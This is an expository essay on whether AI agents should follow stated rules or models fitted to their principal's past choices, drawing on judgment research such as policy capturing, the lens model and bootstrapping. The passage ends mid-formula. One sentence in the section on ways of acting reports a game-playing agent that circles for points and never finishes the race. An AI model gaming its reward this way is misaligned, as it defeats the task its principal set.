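# Should an AI agent act on a fitted model of its principal or on stated rules?

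## Instructions, rules and fitted models of a person

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. It might book a ticket, edit a company's code or answer a customer. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses "principal" in much the same way, to mean a party whose instructions Claude should give weight to. These parties include Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model, and users. Most of the difficulties already appear in the simplest case, with one person and one agent.

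Economists worry that an agent with interests of their own will not serve the principal who hired them. Ellis and Huang (2026) argue in *Should I State or Should I Show?* that AI agents can also fail their principals because people cannot put everything they want into words. In their example, a traveller tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent obeys and buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have wanted to avoid but never ruled out.

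A stated rule is an instruction or standing policy that the principal has put into words. A fitted model is learned from the principal's past choices or behaviour, and the agent uses it to predict or infer what the principal wants. Research on human judgment since the 1960s has often found that a simple model of an expert predicts outcomes better than the expert does, which seems to favour acting on a fitted model.

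Askell and colleagues note that rules are transparent and predictable, that breaches are easy to spot, and that rules work without requiring trust in the good sense of whoever follows them. But rules don't cover every situation, and an agent that applies one rigidly can get a bad result in a case the rule's author didn't foresee. Anthropic mostly addresses this by cultivating good judgment in its agent, Claude. A fitted model is meant to reproduce the principal's judgment instead.

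### A shop owner delegates her refunds

Suppose a shop owner hands refund requests over to an AI agent. She gives it one rule: refunds "only with a receipt, within 30 days". She also gives it a log of her own past decisions, which do not match the rule. She refunds regular customers who have no receipt. On Friday evenings, when she is tired, she turns down requests that she would grant on a Tuesday morning. She is harsher with one group of customers than with others in cases that otherwise look the same. Some months after the handover, she announces that regulars will get no more exceptions.

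### Four ways to act for her

The agent can follow the order literally. Suppose a customer comes in on day 12 with no paper slip, only the confirmation email from the shop's website. The email does not contain the word "receipt", so a literal agent refuses. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, illustrates the danger of literalism with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. A real agent, trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners, went round in circles, scored highly and never finished the race.

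Interpreting the order means working out what the owner meant by it. A receipt proves that the customer bought the item from this shop and when they bought it. The email proves both, so an agent that interprets the order pays. Askell and colleagues want Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want new content. They also warn Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. OpenAI similarly wants its models to prioritize the "letter and spirit" of instructions with higher authority and, in agentic work, to fill in missing details while keeping real-world side effects under control.

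An agent can go further and infer the preferences behind the order by watching what the person does, then help them get what they want. Economists use "revealed preference" for what a person's choices, rather than their words, indicate they want. The standard technique for inferring preferences, inverse reinforcement learning, searches for a reward function (a scoring of outcomes) under which the observed behaviour would have been the best thing to do. Gabriel sees advantages in this approach, since such an agent could respond sensibly in real time when nobody is there to direct it. But many reward functions fit any given behaviour.

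The shop owner's kindness to regulars has at least two explanations. She may want to keep their custom, or she may remember selling them the item and so not need a receipt. Both could fit every line of the log. But if a regular returns something that a shop assistant sold, an agent working from the first explanation will give a refund, and one working from the second will refuse. Choices also give reliable information only about situations that people have actually met, as Gabriel points out, so the log would be little help in the shop's first product recall.

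The agent can also predict the principal's next choice and make it for her without working out what she is aiming at. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, built a system that makes such predictions. They recorded a month of phone use by 20 people, some 1,800 hours of screen time, and trained a model to forecast what each person would do next. During training, a language model scored how closely each forecast matched what the user then did. On a scale from 0 to 1, 17.1% of all forecasts scored at least 0.5, as did 26% of those in which the model was highly confident. That is a fair result, since the next action could be one of thousands.

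One illustration is a person who snoozes an alarm at 7:00, 7:01 and 7:02. A model fitted to this behavior might predict another snooze, probably correctly. Yet an agent that pressed the button for them would be working against the only wish they had recorded, the time on the alarm. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the same point about clicks on links, which may neither benefit a person nor reflect what they value.

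These approaches can lead to different decisions on the same request. A regular customer with no receipt asks for a refund on a Friday evening. The literal agent refuses. The interpreting agent also refuses, because "only with a receipt" can't be read to include someone with no proof at all. A third agent has inferred from the log that the owner wants to keep her regulars, so it gives the refund. A fourth predicts the owner's next choice and may well refuse, because she might refuse at that hour.

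Fitting the model to what she really wants would mean disregarding the refusals she made when tired. Gabriel discusses a target of this kind, informed preferences, which are what the principal would want if they were rational and informed. But the log does not mark which refusals to disregard, so somebody has to supply a standard from outside it, and the method then no longer rests on observation alone.

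### What a fitted model can be

The oldest and plainest form is a regression. For the shop it might look like this:

score = a + b₁ × (has a receipt) + b₂ × (days since purchase) + b₃ × (is a regular)

Fitting the model means choosing the numbers a, b₁, b₂ and b₃ so that requests the owner granted score high and requests she refused score low. The agent then pays whenever a new request scores above some threshold. The same log could instead be used to fit a reward function, which assigns values to outcomes such as paying a false claim or losing a regular customer. Unlike the regression, which describes her answers, a reward function is a hypothesis about her aims, so an agent can use it to choose actions she never tried, such as offering store credit.

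A language model supplied with the owner's history is a fitted model too, even if nobody estimates any weights for her. *Less Is Personal* (2026) describes the main ways of supplying that history. Developers can encode the user in the model's parameters or in a fixed written profile, or they can leave the model unchanged and, for each request, retrieve some of the user's past records into the prompt. Picking the records takes care, because a record can closely resemble the request and still show nothing particular to the user. For example, the agent learns little about the owner from the fact that she refunded a broken kettle on day three, with a receipt, because almost any shopkeeper would have done the same.

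A model can begin to predict a person's choices from very little history. Ellis and Huang gave a language model 13 of a person's choices between lotteries, and it predicted that person's later choices slightly better than a model given the person's written instructions. *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) used a larger record, in which 19 computer scientists spent five weeks choosing among actions that a research agent proposed for its reports, such as adding a section on datasets. Language models that saw a sample of everybody's past selections did little better than chance at predicting an individual's selections. Predictions improved most when the model saw that user's own full history of selections.

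Commercial products already hold rough models of their users. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot's memory can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI distinguishes this memory, which develops across conversations, from custom instructions, which the user gives directly. The effect can be modest, as in the example in OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* of a user who once mentions liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. Users can read a summary of the memory and correct it, though the summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a similar use of memory in Cowork, the company's agent for office tasks. A user who asks Cowork to draft an update for a manager need not explain who the manager is or how the manager likes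 updates written, if this came up in earlier chats.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses both stated rules and learned notes. According to Anthropic, the user writes standing instructions in a file named CLAUDE.md, and Claude writes its own notes, called auto memory, based on the user's corrections and preferences. Both load at the start of every conversation, and Claude treats them as context, not as binding rules. To block an action regardless of what Claude decides, the user has to set up a hook, a command that runs automatically at a fixed point. Auto memory can contain stated instructions as well as inferences. If a user tells Claude to remember "always use pnpm, not npm" (two tools for installing software packages), that instruction goes into auto memory with the notes Claude made unasked.

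### What the model drops, keeps and misses

Suppose the agent runs a regression fitted to the owner's log, with columns for the receipt, the days since purchase, whether the customer is a regular, and the customer's postcode.

The regression largely removes her Friday strictness, which is noise, meaning variation in a person's judgments of similar cases that reflects nothing they would stand by. Because the data has no column for the hour, the model gives the same answer to the same request whenever it comes in, and her tired refusals only slightly lower the chance of a refund all week. This apparent improvement on her own judgment comes from the missing column. If the time of day is added, or a language model is given the raw log with its timestamps, the model can learn the Friday pattern like any other. Training that scores the model on matching her next choice will push it to do so.

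A model fitted to the owner's refund log reproduces her exception for regulars. The stated rule omits that exception, which is the best argument for having the model. But the model also reproduces her harshness towards one group, which is bias, meaning error that recurs in the same direction. Leaving the group out of the columns may not help, because a postcode can stand in for it. Gabriel warns that a system which responds to people's preferences could end up acting on data that reflects entrenched discrimination. A regression doesn't separate the exception from the bias, because in both cases something about the customer shifts the odds of a refund, and the log doesn't record which is a courtesy and which is a prejudice. The owner would have to say which of them she stands by.

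Her announcement has no effect on the model, because the log contains only her decisions. The model is therefore misspecified, meaning that it leaves out something that matters. Even new decisions correct it slowly. Suppose she granted 160 of 200 refund requests from regulars without receipts before the change, then stepped in and refused the next ten herself. A model that counts all 210 requests equally would still put the chance of a refund at 76%. An agent that reads the announcement can adjust the same day. But people don't always announce changes. When Balepur and colleagues went back to their users, they found that people disagreed with some of their own past selections because their goals had changed.

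Whether the agent should follow the log or the rule depends on two questions. The first is which method better matches what the principal would decide, and the answer may depend on whether that means the decision she would make tonight or the one she would defend tomorrow. The second is which method the agent is entitled to use. Gabriel finds it unclear why revealed preferences should have any authority over what an artificial agent does, and the shop example gives that doubt some support. The owner might excuse a regular customer from showing a receipt and still expect a new assistant to insist on one. An agent in the assistant's position could predict her decisions perfectly and still not have permission to pay.

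## How policy capturing models a judge

The claim that a model can decide better than the person it copies comes from research on policy capturing. In policy capturing, a researcher fits a statistical model, usually a regression, to a person's judgments in order to recover how that person weighs information. Psychologists call the person a judge, whether they grade corn or diagnose patients, and each piece of information about a case is a cue. Judgmental bootstrapping goes a step further and puts the model in the judge's place. According to Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes coined the term, from the idea that forecasters can lift themselves by their own bootstraps. (Statisticians use "bootstrapping" for an unrelated method of resampling data.)

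The researcher fits a formula to the judge's own answers, without using any information about how the cases turned out. The formula may still predict outcomes better than those answers did.

### From judgments to a formula

Researchers start by identifying the cues the judge might use. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe a study of how British judges decide on bail. The researchers drew nine cues, such as the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's ties to the community, from sources that included legal guidelines, interviews and observed hearings. They combined the cues into 41 hypothetical cases and posted them to 81 judges, who chose between unconditional bail, bail with conditions, and custody for each case. Seven cases were duplicates, which showed whether a judge gave the same answer twice.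 The researchers held back another seven to test the model.

People don't always know what sways them. Armstrong gives the example of an interviewer who thinks she is assessing job skills but is influenced by the candidate's height, looks or accent. He therefore recommends starting with every variable that might matter. The final list has to be short, since regression seldom works well with more than five variables, and he would drop any whose fitted effect contradicts the expert's beliefs. He suggests using at least 20 cases if they are invented and more than 100 if they are real, because variables in real records often rise and fall together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

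Researchers also need to code the cues sensibly. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) describes models in which each cue is coded so that a higher value always moves the judgment in the same direction. In academic hiring, for example, having no publications counts against a candidate, but Armstrong thinks a very large number also raises doubts about quality, so he would replace the count with two yes/no columns, one for having published at all and one for having published more than six papers.

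The regression is a constant plus a weighted sum of the cues, as in the shop example. The usual fitting method, least squares, chooses the constant and weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the predictions and the judge's answers. This splits each judgment into a fitted part, which is the formula's prediction, and a residual, which is the difference between that prediction and the judge's answer. Bootstrapping uses only the fitted part.

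Suppose the shop owner scores eight invented refund requests from 0 to 10, once on a Tuesday morning and again on a Friday evening. A score of 5 or more means she would pay the refund.

| Customer | Receipt | Days since purchase | Tuesday | Friday | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | no | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Stranger | no | 40 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Stranger | yes | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Stranger | yes | 40 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
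| Regular | no | 10 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Regular | no | 40 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Regular | yes | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Regular | yes | 40 | 9 | 5 | 8 |

Least squares, applied to all 16 of her scores, gives

score = 4.67 + 4 × (has a receipt) − 0.067 × (days since purchase) + 2 × (is a regular)

The model adds four points for a receipt and two for being a regular, and subtracts two for a month's delay. Its scores correlate with hers at .82. Eight cases are far too few for real use, but enough to show later what the discarded residual can contain.

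### From corn judges to factory managers

Armstrong traces the method to Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, who argued in 1923 that researchers could study jobs involving thinking as systematically as manual work. Wallace relied on studies that Hughes had published in 1917. Experts at that time rated corn in the spring to predict the size of the crop. Hughes had them rate 500 ears and built a model of a typical expert. The model matched the experts' ratings closely but correlated only weakly with the actual yield. It also showed that the experts put too much weight on ear length.

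The psychologist Kenneth Hammond brought the idea into the study of clinical judgment in 1955. He borrowed a framework from Egon Brunswik, who worked mainly on perception and held that people perceive the world only through several imperfect cues, as if through a lens. Hammond wanted to treat the clinician as "an instrument to be understood in terms of a probability model". Dhami and Mumpower describe one study he reported, in which ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from the Rorschach inkblot test. A model of each clinician was fitted on 39 patients, and its predictions for the other 39 had a median correlation of .85 with the clinician's own estimates.

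Hoffman (1960) warned in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* that a model can reproduce a judge's answers without following the judge's thought process. He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, but their crystals have different structures, so the chemical formula cannot distinguish them. Similarly, X + Y and √(X² + Y² + 2XY) always give the same result for positive numbers, so even perfect prediction would not reveal which of them a judge was computing. Hammond and two colleagues still came close to saying that clinicians do regressions in their heads when, in 1964, they called clinicians' inferences "nearly identical" with multiple regression. Hammond later admitted to having overemphasised the technique.

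Hoffman also described a judge whose account of his own method predicted his ratings less well than a weighted sum did. The judge, a counselling psychologist, was asked to rate people's sociability from a profile of eight test scores. He described an elaborate procedure in which some scores counted only in pairs and middling scores hardly counted. A model built to that description correlated at .88 with his ratings, while a simple weighted sum of the scores reached .91. Hoffman offered this single case as an illustration, and it doesn't show that the judge actually made his ratings by adding up scores.

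The coefficients also don't reveal a judge's reasons. Hoffman worked through an example in which a column gets a weight of −.566, although it has no correlation with the judgments, because it corrects for something in another column. The weight would be the same if the judge had never been given the information in that column. So an agent could use the refund formula to predict the owner's decisions, but it would have no grounds for telling a customer that the owner values loyalty at two points.

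Bowman (1963), in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*, was less interested in how managers think than in improving how they schedule production and employment. The usual approach would be to model costs and calculate the best plan. Bowman kept the form of a decision rule but took its coefficients from the managers' past decisions. Kunreuther (1969), in *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making*, restates the theory as the claim that a manager decides well on average but may vary a great deal from one decision to the next. If so, a rule that captures the average would keep the manager's good sense and remove the variation.

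Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, quotes the psychologists Dudycha and Naylor, who argued in 1966 that people tend to find the right strategy but fail to apply it consistently. They concluded that once researchers have the strategy, the human should be "replaced by his own strategy". Whether that is good advice depends on what is in the residual, the part of the person's judgments that the model doesn't explain.

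### The lens model equation

Answering that takes a criterion, meaning an outcome or standard against which to score the judgments. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* gives the example of physicians who judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from patients' biopsy slides. The criterion was how many months each patient survived. A researcher can run two regressions on the same cues from the slides, one to predict the physician's judgments and one to predict survival. Five correlations then describe the physician's performance:

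- r_a, or achievement, is the correlation between the judgments and the criterion.
- R_e is the correlation between the criterion and its best linear prediction from the cues. It measures how predictable the environment is.
- R_s is the correlation between the judgments and their best linear prediction from the cues. It measures how closely a weighted sum reproduces the judge.
- G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is high when the judge's weights lead to much the same ranking of cases as the best weights would.
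- C is the correlation between the two sets of residuals.

The lens model equation, in the form that Tucker gave it in 1964, connects them:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

The derivation starts by standardizing the judgments and the criterion to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that their correlation equals the average of their product. Each variable is a fitted part plus a residual, so multiplying them gives four products. Least squares leaves each residual uncorrelated with every cue, and therefore with any weighted sum of cues, so the two products that pair a fitted part with a residual average zero. The fitted parts have standard deviations R_e and R_s and correlate at G, which gives the equation's first term. The residuals have standard deviations √(1 − R_e²) and √(1 − R_s²) and correlate at C, which gives the second.

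The derivation does not depend on psychology. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* rightly calls the equation a mathematical identity, and it would hold even for judgments made by rolling dice. Because the equation contains only correlations, it does not measure overall leniency. If a judge scored every refund request two points too high, her r_a would not change, and an agent that copied her would still need a threshold for paying refunds.

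Goldberg used the equation to find the validity of the model, r_m, which is the correlation between the model's predictions and the criterion. The model's output is a weighted sum of the cues, so its R_s is exactly 1 and the second term disappears:

r_m = G·R_e

If C is zero, the judge's achievement is G·R_e·R_s, which is the model's achievement multiplied by R_s. A judge with an R_s of .80 therefore gets only 80% of the accuracy they would get by applying their own weights consistently.

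### When the judge beats the model

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected these statistics for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. On average, G was .81, R_e was .79 and R_s was .80. With those values, the model scores .81 × .79, or about .64. If C is zero, the judge scores .64 × .80, or about .51.

The judge can close the gap only through the second term, where C is multiplied by √(1 − .79²) × √(1 − .80²), or about .37. To make up the missing .13, C would have to be about .35. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average C of .05, which lifts the judge to about .53. (The average achievement they report is .55, a little higher because the average of a product differs from the product of the averages.)

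Setting r_a equal to r_m gives the break-even value for any judge:

C = G × R_e/√(1 − R_e²) × √((1 − R_s)/(1 + R_s))

The judge beats the model whenever C is higher than this. The threshold is lower for a judge who already behaves almost like a weighted sum, because the model gains little from removing the residual. Raising R_s from .80 to .95, with the other averages unchanged, lowers the threshold to .17. The threshold is also lower where the cues predict the outcome poorly. With R_e at .50 and R_s back at .80, it is .16. Goldberg notes that if a weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome perfectly, the model always beats a judge who has any positive validity.

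A high C means that the judge knows something the linear model misses. Karelaia and Hogarth mention that this can happen when the researcher has left out a variable or the judge uses the cues non-linearly. A physician might notice a feature of the slide that nobody coded, or know that two features are dangerous only in combination. That knowledge affects the residual of the physician's judgments. If the feature or combination does bear on survival, it also affects the residual of the criterion, so the two residuals are correlated. Random variation in the physician's judgments can't produce this correlation, except by chance in a small sample.

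The average C of .05 may understate how common such knowledge is. Many of the laboratory papers gave no value for C, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero. That is reasonable for artificial tasks, where the experimenter generates the outcomes from the cues and there is little else to know, but less so for working experts. In tasks with expert judges, C averaged .17, G .68, R_e .74 and R_s .83. Those averages put the break-even value of C at about .23. The model would still predict better than the judge, but only by about .50 to .48.

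In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) asked how widely the conditions for the model's success hold. The judge's weights must be roughly right in direction, so that G·R_e is positive. The judge must also depart from a weighted sum in ways that have little to do with the outcome. Camerer combined results from many studies with psychologically plausible evidence about how such quantities are related, and concluded that bootstrapping will improve judgments slightly under almost any realistic task conditions. He therefore thought people could apply it "blindly" where the criterion is missing or vague. It is also most useful there, because with good outcome data a researcher could fit a model to the outcomes and wouldn't need the judge's answers.

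Blind use relies on the judge being typical. Without a criterion, nobody can calculate G, R_e or C to check whether a particular judge is an exception. If the judge's weights point the wrong way, G is negative and blind use goes badly wrong. The inconsistency that would make a good judge less accurate then limits the damage. Armstrong's example is academic reviewers, who in a number of experiments were biased against surprising and important findings. He writes that researchers with such findings should hope the system is unreliable, since that gives them some chance of getting published.

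### Is the residual noise or policy?

Karelaia and Hogarth call R_s "response consistency", and Goldberg's case for the model begins with the clinician who "has his days" and answers differently when bored or tired. On this reading, an R_s below 1 means that the judge applies a linear policy unevenly. But R_s only measures how well a weighted sum fits the judge's answers. A judge who followed a nonlinear rule exactly, and always gave the same answer to the same case, would also have an R_s below 1.

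According to Dhami and Mumpower, Hammond and his colleagues distinguished "cognitive control" from "consistency" in 1975. Cognitive control is the fit between a judge and the judge's model, while consistency is the similarity between repeated judgments of identical cases. Only repeated judgments can tell the two apart, so the bail study included duplicate cases to measure consistency.

Hoffman had shown earlier how to use such repeats. Judges 15 and 18 rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues, then rated the same profiles again some days later. A linear model's predictions correlated .948 with Judge 15's ratings and .829 with Judge 18's. The judges' reliabilities, which reflect how well their repeated ratings agreed, were .876 and .836. Dividing the model's correlation by the square root of the reliability estimates how well the model would fit if the ratings contained no noise.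 For Judge 15 the result is slightly above 1, so the linear model captured everything stable in the ratings. For Judge 18 it is .907, which leaves 17.7% of the variance unexplained even after allowing for noise, so this judge was apparently doing something systematic that the model lacked.

Some of the clinicians in Goldberg's study may have been like Judge 18. Goldberg analysed a set of diagnoses collected by the psychologist Paul Meehl, and treated departures from the linear model mainly as unreliability. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalyses the same data with models that account for how widely the scores within a patient's profile are scattered. These models fit the clinicians' judgments better than the linear one, which suggests that some of the departures reflected the clinicians' policies.

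The same thing happens in the refund table. The model gives 4 points both to the stranger with no receipt on day 10 and to the regular with no receipt on day 40, so it refuses both. On Tuesday the owner gave both of them 5 and would have paid. That morning's scores alone couldn't show whether she had a reason or was just in a good mood. On Friday she gave the regular 5 again but the stranger 1, so only her generosity to the stranger depended on the day.

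Across all 16 scores, the model leaves a third of the variance unexplained. Changes in her scores between Tuesday and Friday account for 22 percentage points of the total variance. The other 11 are stable and come from a rule that a weighted sum cannot express. A receipt adds six points, on average, to a stranger's request but only two to a regular's, because she already trusts her regulars. The model adds four points for a receipt in either case. One more column, marking regulars who have a receipt, would let the model reproduce her average score in all eight cases, and the regular on day 40 would get the money.

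If the aim is to predict an outcome, keeping a stable rule of this kind helps only when the rule tracks the outcome, that is, when it contributes to C, because a judge can be perfectly consistent about something irrelevant. It's unclear whether the same test makes sense for the owner's refund policy, since it isn't obvious what the criterion would be.

Repetition has limits too. If the owner had scored the requests on two Tuesdays, her Friday strictness would not have appeared, and if she had scored them on two Fridays, it would have looked like policy. Her harshness towards one group of customers would probably appear every time, so repetition would not separate it from her policy either. An ordinary log of decisions is even less useful for this because it seldom contains the same case twice. To find out what its model discards, an agent would have to show her some old requests again, on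 different days, without showing her earlier decisions.

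## How often the model outperforms the judge

In most published comparisons, a model of a judge predicts outcomes better than the judge does, but usually by a small margin. Formulas with randomly chosen weights often do as well as the model, so it is doubtful that the model's advantage comes from capturing the judge's own policy.

### Psychologists and students

The best-known comparison is Goldberg's reanalysis of judgments that Meehl collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist saw the profiles of 861 psychiatric patients on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that produces 11 scores, and rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Each patient already had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis, which was used to check the ratings. Meehl chose the task because clinicians believed the pattern across the scores mattered more than the individual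 scores, which should put a weighted sum at a disadvantage.

Goldberg fitted a regression to each psychologist's ratings. On average, the psychologists' ratings correlated with the diagnoses at .28, and the models' predictions correlated with them at .31. Of the 29 models, 25 did better than the psychologist they were fitted to, none by more than .07. The other four did worse by about .01 or less. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), gives the number of models that did better as 26.

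These figures come from the same cases that Goldberg used to fit the models, so he also fitted models on part of the profiles and tested them on the rest. When he used half of the profiles, 86% of the models still outperformed their judges, and when he used a tenth, or 86 profiles, 72% did. The drop was steeper at the site where the psychologists were most accurate. All 29 models there outperformed their judges when he fitted them on the full 200 profiles, by .05 on average. When he used only 33 profiles, 62% did, by an average of .01. A few dozen past decisions may therefore be too few for a model with 11 cues to improve much on the person who made them.

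Averaging the psychologists' ratings worked better than modelling them. The mean of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated with the diagnoses at .35, compared with .33 for a model of that mean and a lower correlation for the typical model. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, leaving little for a model to remove. A shop owner who decides alone has no colleagues' judgments to average with their own, so more random error remains for a model to remove.

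The models' advantage was larger when students predicted other students' grades. Dawes describes a 1971 study by Wiggins and Kohen in which 80 psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten measures, including aptitude scores, college grades and ratings by peers. All 80 models predicted the grades more accurately than the students they were based on. The average correlation with the actual grades was .33 for the students and .50 for their models. When 41 graduate students at the University of Oregon predicted the same grades, 40 of their models were more accurate than they were, and the average correlation was .37 for the students and .43 for the models.

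Dawes studied admissions to Oregon's psychology department. In 1969 the faculty rated 111 students who had entered in the preceding years, on a scale from "dropped out of the program in academic difficulty" to "outstanding". The admissions committee's original ratings correlated .19 with the faculty's, and the predictions of a model of the committee correlated .25. This is weaker evidence than the other two studies provide. The committee had changed its rating scale, so Dawes could compare its ratings with the faculty's for only 23 students. All of them had been admitted, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the committee turned away applicants who would have failed.

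### The loan officers

In 1979 Dawes knew of one published study in which the judges outperformed their models. Libby had given 43 loan officers from small and large American banks five financial ratios for each of 60 firms, and asked them which 30 had gone bankrupt within three years of their financial statements. The officers classified 44.4 firms correctly on average, against 43.3 for their models, and 77% of the officers beat their own model. Libby concluded that bootstrapping, or replacing judges with models of them, had failed in this case. Dawes mentions that this may be because the officers were highly skilled and the criterion highly reliable.

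Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios were very skewed, with most firms close together and a few far out. A regression changes the score by the same amount for each unit increase in a ratio. A firm with ten times the usual ratio therefore gets an extreme score, while a loan officer would probably just consider it very safe. Goldberg rescaled the ratios to make their distributions closer to normal and fitted new models to the same judgments. This time 72% of the models beat their officers.

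The officers' judgments were the same in both analyses, so the reversal came entirely from how the researcher coded the cues. If an agent's model does worse than its principal, its cues may be poorly coded. The agent could compare codings by how well each reproduces the principal's decisions, but without outcome data it couldn't tell which best predicts outcomes.

Dawes adds that a much simpler formula, the ratio of assets to liabilities, beat both the officers and their models. It classified 48 of the 60 firms correctly. Only nine of the 43 officers did better, and three did equally well.

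### How large the gain is on average

Across the 259 task settings in Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis, covering almost 320,000 individual judgments, the average correlation with the criterion is .55 for judges and .64 for their models. If all the scores follow a bell curve, a judge with a correlation of .55 puts two randomly chosen cases in the right order about 69% of the time, and a model with a correlation of .64 does so about 72% of the time.

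The gain depends a good deal on who is judging. It averages .11 for novices, .05 for people with some training and .01 for experts. It averages .10 in laboratory studies and .06 in field studies. It averages .10 where the researchers supplied the value of each cue and .05 where people had to work out the values themselves, as a shop owner does when she inspects a returned kettle. All these averages favour the model, but the advantage is slight in the settings most like skilled everyday work.

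Even these figures may be too high. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that only new cases can really test a bootstrapping model, but they calculated the models' accuracy from lens model statistics, which describe the cases used to fit the models. Each judge made 88 judgments on average, and 25 or fewer in a quarter of the settings, so some of the gain would probably disappear on new cases, as it did at Goldberg's most accurate site.

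*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* is a narrower review, covering 52 tasks from 35 studies. It excludes studies in which people received feedback on their accuracy, because few people get such feedback in real life. The models outperformed the judges in 42 tasks, with a mean gain of .07 (95% confidence interval .01 to .13). The gain was .12 for novices and .03 for experts, with an interval of −.07 to .10 for experts. The two reviews agree closely, but they aren't independent, because they share many studies, including Wiggins and Kohen's.

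The averages hide wide differences between tasks. Students who estimated marathon runners' finishing times did worse than their models by .16 to .24. Forecasters who predicted temperature and rainfall did exactly as well as their models. Clinicians who estimated patients' IQ from the Rorschach inkblot test beat their models by .14 and .17.

It is also unclear whether experts gain less than novices. When the same review corrects for measurement error in a subset of 31 studies, the mean gain rises from .07 to .23 and the order of the two groups reverses, with .22 for experts and .17 for novices. But experts were already ahead in that subset before the correction, at .13 to the novices' .02. The reversal therefore seems to come from the choice of studies and the method of combining them, not from the correction. Only the weather study had experts and novices judge the same tasks, and neither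 group gained anything in it.

For an agent acting on someone's behalf, the most relevant tasks are those with a subjective criterion, where the standard of accuracy is itself a person's judgment. The review has only four of them. The mean gain is .03, and the confidence interval, from −.19 to .25, is too wide to show whether models help or hurt. The individual results are:

| Judges | Task | Criterion | Gain from the model |
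|---|---|---|---|
| 13 physicians | Severity of heart failure | One physician's judgment | .08 |
| 40 general practitioners | Whether to prescribe an antidepressant | A guideline expert | −.05 |
| Oregon admissions committee | Promise of applicants | Later faculty ratings | .06 |
| 22 students | Which of two bags a run of chips came from | A hypothetical "judge" | .15 |

The chips task is a probability puzzle. The average of the other three, weighted by the number of judges, is about −.02. In every task, the judges had to match a standard set by somebody else, so none tested whether a model makes a person's own choices better than that person does.

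### Random and equal weights

The usual explanation for the model's success is that it applies the judge's policy without the judge's random errors. Dawes gave this explanation in 1971 but withdrew it a year later in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, writing "I was wrong". He had begun to wonder whether any linear model would beat the judges, whatever its weights.

To find out, Dawes had an assistant build 10,000 models with random weights for each of several datasets. The assistant first coded each cue so that a higher value pointed towards a higher outcome, then set each weight to the absolute value of a random draw from a normal distribution. Dawes also tried giving every cue the same weight. The cues must be on a common scale for this to work, with the same mean and standard deviation, since otherwise a test score in the hundreds would outweigh a grade average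 between 0 and 4.

The 1979 paper reports results for five datasets. In the last one, people estimated the values of ellipses that experimenters had scored by a formula combining size, eccentricity and greyness. The figures are correlations with the criterion, averaged for the judges, their models and the random weights. The last column is for a regression fitted to the outcomes themselves and tested on new cases.

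| Task | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Values of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – |

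Random weights beat the judge's own weights in three of the five rows, and equal weights beat them in all five. The rows show averages, but Dawes also found hardly any individual judges who did better than equal weights. Only five of Goldberg's 29 psychologists did, and none of Wiggins and Kohen's students did.

Random weights do so well because weights that are somewhat off produce almost the same predictions as the best ones, which von Winterfeldt and Edwards called a "flat maximum". Suppose X and Y are uncorrelated cues on the same scale. The formula 2X + Y gives X twice the weight of Y, and X + 2Y does the reverse, yet their outputs correlate at .80. If X and Y correlate with each other at .50, as an applicant's grades and test scores might, the outputs correlate at .93. Once the signs are right and the cues tend to rise and fall together, changing the weights makes little difference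 to the predictions.

Equal weights have a further, purely mathematical advantage. Suppose M standardized cues have correlations r₁, r₂ and so on up to r_M with the outcome, all of them positive, and an average correlation of r̄ with one another. The sum of the cues then correlates with the outcome at

(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M) / √(M + M(M − 1)r̄)

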